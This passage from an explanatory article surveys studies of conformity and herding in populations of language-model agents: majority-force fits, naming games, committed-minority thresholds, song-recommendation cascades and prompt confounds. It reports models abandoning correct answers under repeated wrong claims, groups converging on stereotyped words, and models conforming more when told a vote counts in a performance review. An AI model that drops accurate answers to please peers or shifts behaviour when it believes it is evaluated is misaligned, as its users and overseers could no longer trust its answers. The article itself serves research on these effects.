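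The majority force, β, is the only number in the formula that differs between models. At β = 0 the agent picks a side at random, and at a very high β it always joins the larger side. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with the majority. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which showed no measurable majority force and leaned slightly against narrow majorities.

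Suppose 30 agents support k and 20 support z, so that m is 0.2. An agent then picks k with probability 0.60 if β is 1, and 0.77 if β is 3. The table compares this split with two splits of a group of 500.

| Split | Majority's lead | Chance of joining the majority, β = 1 | Chance of joining the majority, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 against 20 | 10 | 60% | 77% |
| 300 against 200 | 100 | 60% | 77% |
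| 255 against 245 | 10 | 51% | 53% |

If β is the same at every group size, the majority's pull depends only on the proportions, so a split of 300 to 200 has the same pull as 30 to 20. A lead of ten agents has much less pull in the larger group, but only because it is a smaller share of the whole. For the pull to depend on the number of agents by which the majority leads, rather than on that share, β would have to grow in proportion to the group.

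A falling β means the same split has less pull in a larger group. If β dropped from 3 at 50 agents to 1 at 500, 60% of the agents asked would side with a 60–40 majority, instead of 77%.

### When can a group agree?

In a group split 60–40, when β is 3, 77% of the agents asked choose the larger side. That is more than the 60% who already support it, so the majority grows. When β is 1, slightly under 60% choose it, and the majority stops growing. A very large group can therefore sustain a majority only if β is above 1. Below that, the group hovers around an even split, with agents constantly changing sides.

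Unanimity requires more. When everyone else supports k, an agent still picks z with a probability of about e^(−2β). Multiplying this by N gives the average number of strays, which is one when

β = (ln N) / 2

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same approximate threshold from the size of the group's random fluctuations. Above the threshold, these fluctuations soon bring every agent into agreement, whereas below it unanimity requires a rare coincidence, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

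A model's critical size is the group size at which its β falls to the threshold. The first preprint set the threshold at β = 1 and noted that this gives an upper limit on the critical size. A later revision set it at (ln N)/2, which lowered the estimates. The table gives the published figures reported in ScienceAlert's *1000 ai agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*. Its last column gives the threshold at each critical size, which by definition is roughly the model's β there.

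| Model | Size at which β reaches 1 | Published critical size | Implied β at the published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 50 | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 150 | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | above 1,000 | about 1,000, possibly more | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | still coordinating at 1,000 | at least 3.5 at 1,000 agents |

Between the first two rows, β drops steeply for both models. GPT-4o's β falls from about 2.2 to 1 while the group less than doubles, which would lower its chance of joining the majority at a 60–40 split from 71% to 60%. In the earlier formula for influence, s × k^t / (N − 1)^u, the shift at a fixed split scales as N^(t − u). Based on these two points, t − u is roughly −1 for both models, so doubling both camps would about halve the majority's pull in logits. In the last section's small meetings, by contrast, larger groups with the same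 proportions had slightly more influence.

The results for the largest groups come from only a few runs. In the first preprint, GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach consensus is an average of three runs with 500 agents, but a single run with 1,000.

The fall in β is the evidence that agents become harder to sway in larger groups. A critical size alone wouldn't show this, because the β needed to reach unanimity quickly rises with the size of the group. A model with a constant β of 3 would stop reaching unanimity quickly at about 400 agents, even though each agent would respond to a given split exactly as before.

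A group that misses the threshold can still agree almost completely. With 80 agents and a β of 2.2, the formula predicts that only about one agent at a time will differ from the majority, leaving nearly 99% in agreement. The University of Konstanz's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, instead describes larger groups as splitting into two factions that each stick to their own choice. But agents couldn't deliberately stick to their choices, because the prompt never tells them what they chose before.

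### Can the models find the majority?

β could fall simply because models lose count in long lists. De Marzo and colleagues tested this with a prompt that asked for the most frequent letter in a sequence of k's and z's. In the harder version, k made up a random proportion between 40% and 60%. The table shows how often six of the models were right.

| Model | 51 letters | 201 letters | 501 letters |
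|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 76.0% | 71.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.5% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 79.5% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.5% | 79.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.5% | 90.0% | 93.0% |

An agent with a β of 1 would choose the more common letter in only about 55% of such lists. Llama 3 70B's β is about 1 in groups of 50, but it found the majority in 80.5% of the lists of 51 letters. Models that counted better also didn't always have a stronger majority force. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no measurable majority force, did better at 51 letters than GPT-4 Turbo, which had one of the strongest. The researchers conclude that the social wording of the main prompt matters, and that a failure to count does not fully explain the weak majority force in some models.

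The control differs from the main experiment in two ways. It uses a plain sequence of letters, whereas the main prompt puts a random name before each one. It also tells the model to look for the majority, which the main prompt never does.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, challenged the researchers' conclusion by repeating the main experiment with one sentence added to the original prompt, which gave the number of supporters on each side. GPT-4o's β then stopped falling as the group grew. The added sentence also draws attention to the majority, so it may do more than remove the need to count. In another control, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and its answers were about as reliable at every group size.

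Itkin takes both results as evidence that the decline comes from turning a list into a count. But the second result fits the original counting control better, because GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when asked to. The explanation most consistent with all three tests is that GPT-4o often fails to work out which opinion is ahead when asked only which one it wants to support, and fails more often as the list gets longer.

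If agents in a large group ignore the majority because they haven't noticed it, adding a vote count to the prompt could restore the majority's full pull. A system that relies on its size to protect against that pull could then lose its protection.

### Newer models

All ten models in the original experiment date from 2023 or 2024 and are now several generations old. The more capable ones followed the majority more strongly. In groups of 50, β correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. It correlated at 0.49 with how much text a model can read at once, which could be chance with only ten models. If capability is the cause, newer models should keep following the majority in larger groups.

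Itkin's replication included two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. The table's critical sizes are the group sizes at which β would fall to 1. Itkin estimated them by simulating groups with each model's fitted responses, not by running hundreds of live agents.

| Model | How β changes as the group grows | Estimated critical size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | stays at its maximum | none |
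| GLM-5.2 | stays at its maximum | none |
| DeepSeek-chat | stays at about 1.9 | none |
| GPT-4 Turbo | falls slowly | about 1,600 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | falls | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | falls | about 900 |

The finding that β falls in some models and not in others is more reliable than the estimated group sizes. The estimate of 900 for GPT-4o is six times the 150 that De Marzo and colleagues first found with the same threshold. Itkin acknowledges that the method overestimates β in small groups. Itkin also tested Llama 3.3 instead of the original Llama 3.

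"None" also doesn't guarantee unanimous agreement at every group size. DeepSeek-chat's β of 1.9 is below the stricter threshold of (ln N)/2 in groups of more than about 45 agents. Those larger groups would keep a lasting majority of about 97%.

The strength of the majority's pull in small groups doesn't predict whether it will weaken as the group grows. GPT-4o's β, which measures this pull, started at about 7 and fell in larger groups, while DeepSeek-chat's started at 1.9 and did not fall. An agent that responds to the ratio between the two sides would be expected to have a steady β, since a 60–40 split is 1.5 to 1 at any group size.

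Itkin also found that agents always joined a three-to-one majority, whatever the size of the group. A low β can't explain this, since at β = 1 the formula predicts that only 73% of agents would join such a majority. The decline in GPT-4o and the Llama model may therefore apply only to close splits. If so, a single β understates how strongly an agent in a large group responds to a clear majority.

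Tests of other recent models suggest the same. De Marzo and colleagues tested the three models mentioned in the last section, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500, and β held steady or rose slightly. Besides using different models, this test differed from the original because the models chose between opinions with content, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. There are few other results to check these against because, as *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025) points out, most studies of AI populations compare a group with a single agent and never vary the group's size.

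### Agents with nothing to give up

An agent choosing between k and z has no prior opinion to give up and, without the list, would choose more or less at random, so β measures how far a group moves an undecided agent. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, quotes De Marzo describing the set-up as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". De Marzo argues that this isolates conformity in its purest form and that goals or rewards would probably make coordination easier. That may be true when everyone gains from agreeing, but it may not hold for an agent that has a reason to think the majority is wrong.

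Testing agents on opinions with content comes closer to testing persuasion, because the models have leanings on them. In the same test of groups of 20 to 500, De Marzo and colleagues found that these leanings tended to weaken as the group grew. They suggest that a longer list of other agents' opinions dilutes the agent's own preference.

A larger group can be more persuasive even if β doesn't change, because the agent's own leaning may be weaker. In a hypothetical example, β is 2 and 60% of the group supports an opinion that the agent leans against. If the leaning, h, is −0.3, the agent chooses the majority's opinion 40% of the time. If the leaning weakens to −0.1 in a larger group, the agent chooses that opinion 60% of the time.

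Neither experiment includes arguments, and when agents exchange messages, the number of supporters may not be enough to predict what they do. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) fitted a related physical model to more than 10,000 communities of agents that repeatedly sent messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, the agents with the correct answer had the strongest pull. A formula with one β for all agents would miss this because it gives each supporter the same weight.

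Talking doesn't guarantee agreement in larger groups, either. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents try to agree on a number when none of them preferred a particular one. Larger groups succeeded less often, mostly because they stalled or ran out of time. This result is about whole groups and doesn't show that any one agent became harder to persuade.

The list of names is an unusual way to learn what a group thinks. In a group of 1,000, each agent reads 999 names and letters before it answers. Agents in a working system are more likely to see a summary, a vote count or a few recent messages, and agents that form a convention by meeting in pairs never see the whole group. In these cases, β may not fall as the group grows.

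### The comparison with Dunbar's number

De Marzo and colleagues compare their critical sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar based it on the relation between brain size and group size in primates. The first preprint plots humans at about 200 on the same chart as the models, and AlphaGalileo reports that the best models have a "Dunbar number" of about 1,000.

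Dunbar's number and the models' figure measure different things. Dunbar's number concerns relationships that people maintain for years, in groups that stay together without being unanimous. The models' figure is the largest group in which agents with no memory soon all choose the same letter after reading everyone else's choice. No humans did that task, and a person who wanted to join the majority could count the letters, even with 999 names on the list. ScienceAlert also urges caution, because people coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals, none of which the agents had. A fair comparison would require giving people the same lists and fitting a β to their choices.

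## Can group outcomes change with size when individual susceptibility does not?

They can, even if the agents never see one another's choices. Suppose a persuasive message raises each agent's chance of choosing option A over option B from 50% to 52%, and the agents then vote independently. Without the message, each option wins about half the time. The table gives A's chance of winning with the message.

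| Agents voting | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 101 | 66% |
| 401 | 79% |
| 2,500 | 98% |

If each agent picks A with probability p, A leads by N(2p − 1) votes on average, while the random variation in that lead is only about √N votes. The ratio of the two is

(2p − 1)√N

or 0.2 for 25 agents and 2 for 2,500. In the larger vote, B wins only if chance runs about two standard deviations against A. (The Marquis de Condorcet used the same arithmetic in 1785 to argue that large juries of slightly reliable people are very reliable.)

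A researcher who recorded only the winner would find that the message raised A's chance of winning by 8 percentage points in the small group and 48 in the large one, even though it moved each agent by 2 points in both.

### Agents that can't tell how large their group is

When agents do influence one another, their responses may also change with the size of the group. One experimental game rules out such a change. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) had language models play a naming game, in which pairs of agents try to pick the same word. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) then varied the number of players.

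A program pairs two agents at random from the group, and each picks one of two words without seeing the other's pick. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt lists its last five encounters, with its own word, its partner's word and the points. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a larger group, so an agent in a group of 10,000 gets the same kind of prompt as an agent in a pair. Susceptibility here means how an agent's remembered encounters change its next choice, and that can't depend on group size.

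Flint and colleagues worked out this response rule once for each model and pair of words, then reused it. Each encounter has four possible outcomes, so an agent can have 1,365 memories (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024). For each memory, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt and calculated each word's probability from the model's token scores. A simulated agent looks up its memory in this list and picks a word at random using the probabilities listed there. Simulating thousands of agents this way takes little compute.

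The shortcut seems accurate. The 2025 preprint of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* compares stored probabilities from Microsoft's Phi-4 with 1,000 of the model's freely written answers for each of 64 shorter memories. The two differed significantly for four memories, about as many as chance alone would produce. Results from live groups also matched closely in the three cases checked.

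### Neutral agents and biased groups

The four models were Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, and every agent in a group used the same one. The researchers chose eleven pairs of words that carry social stereotypes, to see whether groups develop biases that single agents lack. They found three patterns in groups of 24, and both GPT-4o and Llama showed all of them:

- Single agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on "Mexican" more often than that leaning would suggest.
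- Single agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups usually settled on "African".
- Single agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups usually settled on "gay".

Ashery and colleagues traced how a group can develop a preference that its members lack, using Llama 3.1 70B agents that chose between the letters Q and M. In its first encounter, an agent picks M 50.8% of the time, which isn't significantly different from half. After one encounter, it nearly always keeps a letter that matched and drops one that didn't. It does this about equally for both letters, so M's average stays close to half, at 48.7%.

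A preference between the letters appears at the third choice. An agent that played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, picks M 85% of the time. An agent with the reverse history, which played Q and met M, then played M and met Q, picks Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the most likely memories, agents now pick M 56.3% of the time. Agents then meet M more often, match on it more often and keep it. All 40 groups of 24 agents ended up on M. Testing an agent with an empty memory would have missed this preference, which lies in how the agent responds to conflicting experience.

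### Why the outcome becomes certain

The strong word is the one a group is more likely to settle on. In every combination of model and words that reached agreement, its chance of winning rose with group size until it won every time. With GPT-4o, "African" won 60% of runs in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and nearly all in groups of 1,000.

With Llama, two agents were enough to make the result certain for "short" and "tall", while QwQ-32B needed about 10,000 for "Black" and "White". Group size could also change which word was favoured. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and this preference reversed only in groups of six or more.

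In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck soon fills most of the agents' memories, and the group settles on it within a few rounds. Agents make their first picks with empty memories, so the winner tends to be the word that single agents prefer. In a large group, thousands of early picks average out, so no word gets a big lead by luck. The agents' memories then hold many different mixes of words, and how the agents respond to those mixes decides the result. For Llama with "straight" and "gay", the preference of single agents and the responses to mixed memories favour different words, which would explain why the favourite changes as the group grows.

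Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large group with what physicists call a mean-field equation, which replaces the individual agents with the fraction of agents in each state. Let x_k be the fraction whose memory is k. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. It follows from the stored response rule. The first term subtracts agents that leave memory k after a new encounter, and the double sum adds those that arrive at it. The equation is deterministic and doesn't contain N, so a population that starts with empty memories can follow only one path. Larger simulated groups follow that path more closely.

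Full agreement on either word can be a resting point of this equation. It is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For most models and words, either only agreement on the strong word is stable, or agreement on either word is stable and the empty starting point leads to the strong one. In the second case, the weak word would survive if the group had begun with it. With Llama and the words "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, and large groups stay mixed indefinitely.

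None of this depends on an agent becoming easier or harder to sway. But the agents have no belief to give up, as with the meaningless letters in the last section.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention?

Ashery and colleagues also tested deliberate persuasion. They started populations in full agreement on one letter, with every agent's memory full of it, then made some agents use the other letter in every encounter. A convention counted as overturned once 95% of recent encounters matched. For most models, these committed agents had 30 rounds to overturn the convention.

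The table gives the smallest number that succeeded, from the counts in the preprint *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). Percentages are of the whole population.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn the strong letter | Needed to overturn the weak letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
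| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 (0%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Llama 3.1's threshold of zero means that its agents abandoned the weak letter without any committed agents, so a whole population can change its choice without being persuaded by anyone.

Llama 3 isn't strictly comparable with the other models because its agents remembered three encounters instead of five, and a shorter memory is quicker to overwrite. Its figures also come from only three runs, compared with ten for the others.

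Each model was tested at only one population size, so the table can't show whether the threshold is a fixed number of committed agents or a fixed share of the population. The rules of the game suggest a share, at least in large populations. A committed agent affects others only when they meet it, and with k committed agents in a population of N, an uncommitted agent's next partner is committed with probability k/(N − 1). If the response rule stays the same, a population ten times larger should need about ten times as many committed agents to reach the threshold. The population would then behave as if its members responded to the share of persuaders, although no agent knows that share or even that there is a population. A lone persuader would have less influence in a larger group because each agent would meet it less often.

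Group outcomes also depend on who meets whom. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) applies the response rules from the 2026 naming game to networks in which agents meet only their neighbours. In one network of 10,000 agents, a few hubs had many connections and most agents had few. With the same agents and the same group size, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions.

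The network could change which word won. When any two GPT-4o agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more agents. When each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. On both networks, the outcome was more certain in larger populations.

### Song recommendations that build on one another

In the naming game, a larger group removes the effect of luck, but this isn't true of every kind of influence. Suppose two songs start with one recommendation each, and each new agent recommends a song with a probability equal to that song's share of the recommendations so far. In this textbook process, known as Pólya's urn, a song's share after many agents is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, and its shares in two separate runs differ by about 33 percentage points on average.

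Adding agents to the queue doesn't help, because later agents copy a ratio that the first few set. Even with 10,000 agents, the early picks always come from a handful, whereas in a naming game of that size, thousands make their first picks at about the same time.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of influence with 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts. In the original, people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in parallel online "worlds", some of which showed how often others had downloaded each song. In the new version, agents with assigned ages, countries and musical tastes took turns. Each saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

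For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs independently. In sixteen other groups, or "worlds", of 720 agents each, the agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order (weak influence), and eight listed the most recommended first (strong influence). Each world started with no recommendations and developed separately.

The researchers measured how far a world departed from independent judgment with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

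D = Σ p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is song i's share of recommendations in that world and q_i is its share among the independent agents. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. It was significantly above zero for every model under both kinds of influence. On average, it was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

The worlds also diverged from one another. When agents chose independently, a song's share differed by about 0.3 percentage points between two random halves of the population. Under strong influence, it differed by 2.4 points between two worlds, more than the average song's share of 2.1%.

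Early choices largely determined later ones. The table compares two correlations under strong influence. The first is between a song's share in a world and its share among the independent agents, and the second is between its share among the first 30 participants and its share among everyone after them.

| Participants | With independent judgment | With the first 30 |
|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.56 | 0.72 |
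| Reasoning models (average of 5) | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average of 8) | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 0.998 |

The second column reflects shared tastes as well as copying, because early and late agents run the same model. GPT-5's correlation with its first 30 agents was high (0.89), but its correlation with independent judgment was nearly as high (0.82). For Gemma 3 4B, shared tastes can explain very little of the correlation.

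Mistakes in the human groups tended to fade over time. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which half agreed better with independent judgment. The later half agreed better in 15 of 16 Music Lab worlds. Among the models, agreement rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The model groups might still have corrected their mistakes in a longer run.

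The comparison with humans is rough. People listened to songs by real bands and could sample as many as they liked, while the models read lyrics and always chose four. People were also much more likely than the models to pick whatever was at the top of a list, so part of their apparent herding under strong influence may have been due to list position more than popularity.

All the worlds with visible counts had 720 agents, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of world size, but it gives some indication. Agents didn't know how many would follow them, so the first 100 agents of a world are equivalent to a world that stopped at 100. For most models, the differences between worlds levelled off or shrank as more agents took part. Part of any shrinkage comes from the noise in small early counts averaging out, and Pólya's urn would produce roughly the same levelling off.

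### Do more capable models herd less?

In the song experiment, more capable models tended to diverge less from their independent judgment. Hashemi and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, general problem-solving and work as an agent. The rank correlation between a model's score and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. More capable models also had smaller differences between worlds, relative to their own independent baselines, with correlations of about −0.7 under both kinds of influence.

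With 13 models, it is hard to say what produces this. The five reasoning models had an average score of 32, compared with 11 for the other eight, so the reasoning models were mostly also the more capable ones. Less susceptible models also didn't reliably self-correct.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In the earlier test with the letters k and z, models with better benchmark scores followed the majority more strongly. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game with meaningless labels. Each group mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, and each agent started with 20 copies of its own model's label in memory. In all seven families, the most capable model's label won most often. When groups mixed only two models, the stronger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time.

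Minegishi and colleagues analysed open models and attribute the stronger models' apparent stubbornness to a tendency of larger models to exaggerate the majority in their own memory. If a label fills 60% of the memory, the model outputs it more than 60% of the time. At the start, the majority label is the model's own, so this tendency keeps the model from switching. If persuaders had filled the memory first, the same tendency should make the larger model follow them more closely.

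These results can be reconciled if capable models make better use of the evidence they have. In a game with meaningless labels, the only evidence is what others have said, so it makes sense to follow it closely. Agents could judge the songs by their titles and lyrics, and those that judged well had less need of the counts. Consistent with this explanation, every model diverged less from independent judgment when agents could read 12 songs instead of four, although choosing 12 songs also forces recommendations to spread out, which would reduce the divergence by itself. Nobody has tested the explanation by giving the same models the same task with and without useful evidence of their own.

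### Working back from the group to one agent

In the independent vote, the tally shows roughly how likely the average agent is to choose A, which the winner alone does not. If 1,300 of 2,500 agents choose A, that chance is probably between 50% and 54%. The tally is much less informative once agents influence one another. For example, a naming game can end in 100% agreement whether the agents' response rule favours the winning word slightly or strongly.

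Different combinations of size and susceptibility can also give the same results. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, models a group in which a speaker sends m randomly sampled labels and the listener moves a fraction α of the way towards them. When agents have a weak preference for one label, the balance between that preference and luck depends on

m × N / α

A group of 800 whose members move 20% of the way towards each message should therefore have about the same mix of winners as a group of 400 whose members move 10%. A record of which label won would not show that the agents in the first group are twice as responsive. Tanaka also ran the game with GPT-4o and the labels "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run in groups of eight, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800.

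A deadline can make a larger group look more resistant even when it allows the same number of interactions per agent. In experiments by Minegishi and colleagues, groups of 24 needed roughly twice as many interactions per agent as groups of three to reach agreement.

If group records include what each agent had read before each choice, researchers can compare agents that had read the same thing in groups of different sizes. If those agents respond alike, any difference in the groups' outcomes comes from how the responses combine. The majority force β estimates how an agent responds to what it has read, so De Marzo and colleagues could use it to compare individual responses in groups of 20 and 500.

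*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) found that a response curve measured in groups of 12 predicted how groups of 24 and 48 would behave, while tests of agents on their own did not predict group behaviour.

Even a detailed record can't separate the effect of meeting many opponents from the effect of how plausible their answer was, which was also the problem with the converts in the ten-agent chats. The two effects can be separated by showing the messages an agent received in a large group to fresh copies of the same model and changing one thing at a time.

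## Could the measured effects come from the prompt and not from the group?

Small models abandon right answers about as often when a wrong answer appears in the prompt as when several people give it, so some of what experiments count as conformity doesn't require a group. The effect of group size is harder to explain away, because a rival explanation has to involve something else that changes as the group grows. Candidates include the length of the prompt, the number of times the persuaders' answer appears, and the number of messages between an early speaker and the final question.

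### Copying a repeated answer

Hu and Qu (2026) removed the speakers from a conformity prompt in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from seven datasets, read six inserted lines, and answered again. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

| Inserted text | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| One request to double-check | 10.3% |
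| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines giving an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six numbered people giving a wrong answer | 57.4% |
| The same wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six named peers who sound fairly sure of it | 66.8% |
| Six members of an expert panel giving it | 79.4% |

Lines attributed to numbered people were less persuasive than lines with no speaker. Rewording each of the six lines left the rate at 65.9%, so the models weren't just copying a string of words. The stated source of the text also had some effect. In a separate test on two of the models, describing the lines as an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97% to 52%. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat a repeated answer as evidence, whoever gives it.

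Copying explains the overall level of conformity better than it explains how conformity grows with group size. Hu and Qu varied the number of lines shown to the same two models. They either repeated one line without naming a speaker or attributed each line to a different person.

| How the wrong answer appears | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line repeated, no speaker | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
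| Each line from a different speaker | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the size effect, because the rate fell by 17 points when the same line was repeated. This is perhaps because the agent takes a single bare line to be the correct answer but takes six copies to be an error. Three different speakers were more persuasive than one, so something about having more speakers mattered, although six were less persuasive than three.

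Recent commercial models are more selective about which answers they adopt. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou gave six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, ten sentences with a missing word. The other participants all chose a word that the model had chosen less often when alone. When the model sometimes wrote that word unprompted, one participant raised its use by 22 percentage points on average and ten raised it by 49. Nearly all of that growth came by the fifth participant. When the word gave the sentence a largely different meaning, ten participants had no effect on average. A model that simply copied the most frequent word in its prompt would have moved toward both kinds of word.

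Plausibility mattered much less to the small models, which abandoned 60.7% of their right answers when the six lines gave a randomly chosen wrong option. (Wrong options in a test are usually written to look plausible, which narrows the gap between the two results.)

Models can also copy errors that they are able to spot. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve models proposed answers from sources such as tools and users. On logic puzzles, some models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. No group was involved, so a single wrong message can be enough to make a model copy an error.

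### A longer prompt

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) separated the number of messages from the amount of text. Four older models received false claims about invented people, together with news reports that repeated each claim. The models had no prior knowledge of these people. The table shows how many of the 80 claims each model accepted.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
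|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three identical, plus seven about other claims | 40% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Three in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Adding seven unrelated reports lowered acceptance about as much as adding seven more copies, so the longer prompt can explain that drop. Unrelated reports didn't make phi4 more sceptical, so prompt length can't explain its drop. Some of phi4's drop may be an artefact, though, because some of its answers to prompts with five or ten reports ran past the length limit and counted as rejections. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the unrelated reports seem to have raised acceptance.

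Neutral statements also had mixed effects in the small meetings described earlier, so there is no general correction for length, and researchers have to measure its effect for each model. Length seems a weak explanation for why conformity rises with group size, though, because six neutral lines in Hu and Qu's experiment raised the rate of abandoned answers by only about 9 points over a simple request to double-check.

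### Position and recency

Kawada and Kellis describe how a message changes a model's preference between the proposed answer and another one with a simple rule:

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + φ

Here φ is the push from the message, and w is the weight the model gives to its earlier preference. An ideal reasoner would have a w of 1, but in arithmetic tests all nine models had a w between 0.20 and 0.65. Kawada and Kellis also found that the combined effect of successive messages was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and that the order of the messages mattered.

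The rule can produce a plateau without any social pressure. Suppose w is 0.5, each message adds 1 to the log-odds, and an undecided model updates after every message. Its log-odds are 1 after one message, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, and they never pass 2, because each new message halves the weight of the earlier ones. Diminishing returns could therefore come from the reduced weight of earlier messages. This applies most directly when messages arrive one at a time, and a model that reads them all in one prompt may weigh them differently.

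Random ordering stops either side from always having the last word, but it doesn't remove this kind of forgetting. A fixed order leaves both problems. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the ally always answered fourth of seven, so three opponents always spoke after it. This may partly explain why allies helped so little.

### Recognising a famous experiment

Language models are trained on text that describes Asch's experiments and their results. A model that recognises the set-up might give the answer expected of a subject.

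Researchers tested this in August 2026 with three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B. Five scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer to an easy matching task. The researchers described the task as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment in half of the prompts and as a routine perception task in the other half. They ran each version both with line lengths and with strings of invented symbols, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

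Without the famous name, no model conformed in more than 1% of trials. With it, the two Llama models still hardly ever conformed, but gpt-oss-120B did so in 83% of trials with lines and 39% with symbols. In some of these trials, it gave the right answer and then switched to the group's.

The researchers also tried adding a sentence that described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. When the prompt also named the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of trials with lines but only 4% with symbols, as one would expect if it were recalling the original experiment. The figures for gpt-oss-120B were 97% and 86%, so its behaviour depended less on the familiar lines. Telling a model that it is in a conformity experiment may also work as an instruction to conform. Giving the experiment a false name would help separate this effect from recall, but the researchers didn't try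 that.

The number of peers was always five, so these results don't directly test the effect of group size. If a model were imitating Asch's published results, its conformity should stop rising after about three opponents. Conformity kept rising beyond that in most of Bellina and colleagues' models, and it rose up to five opponents in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, which used a task that looks nothing like Asch's. It is harder to rule out that models recognize they are being tested. The prompts in *LLMs Trust Their Own* begin by telling the model it is participating in a study.

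### Obeying an implied instruction

Bito and colleagues showed that one sentence in the prompt can change how much a model conforms. Six models voted on whether to display a banana or an apple, a choice with no correct answer, after hearing the opposite preference from their peers. A sentence about who will see the vote gives no information about which fruit looks better. The table shows how many models conformed more with each added sentence than with its opposite.

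| What the prompt stated | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| The others would see the model's name and vote | 4 of 6 |
| The vote would count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
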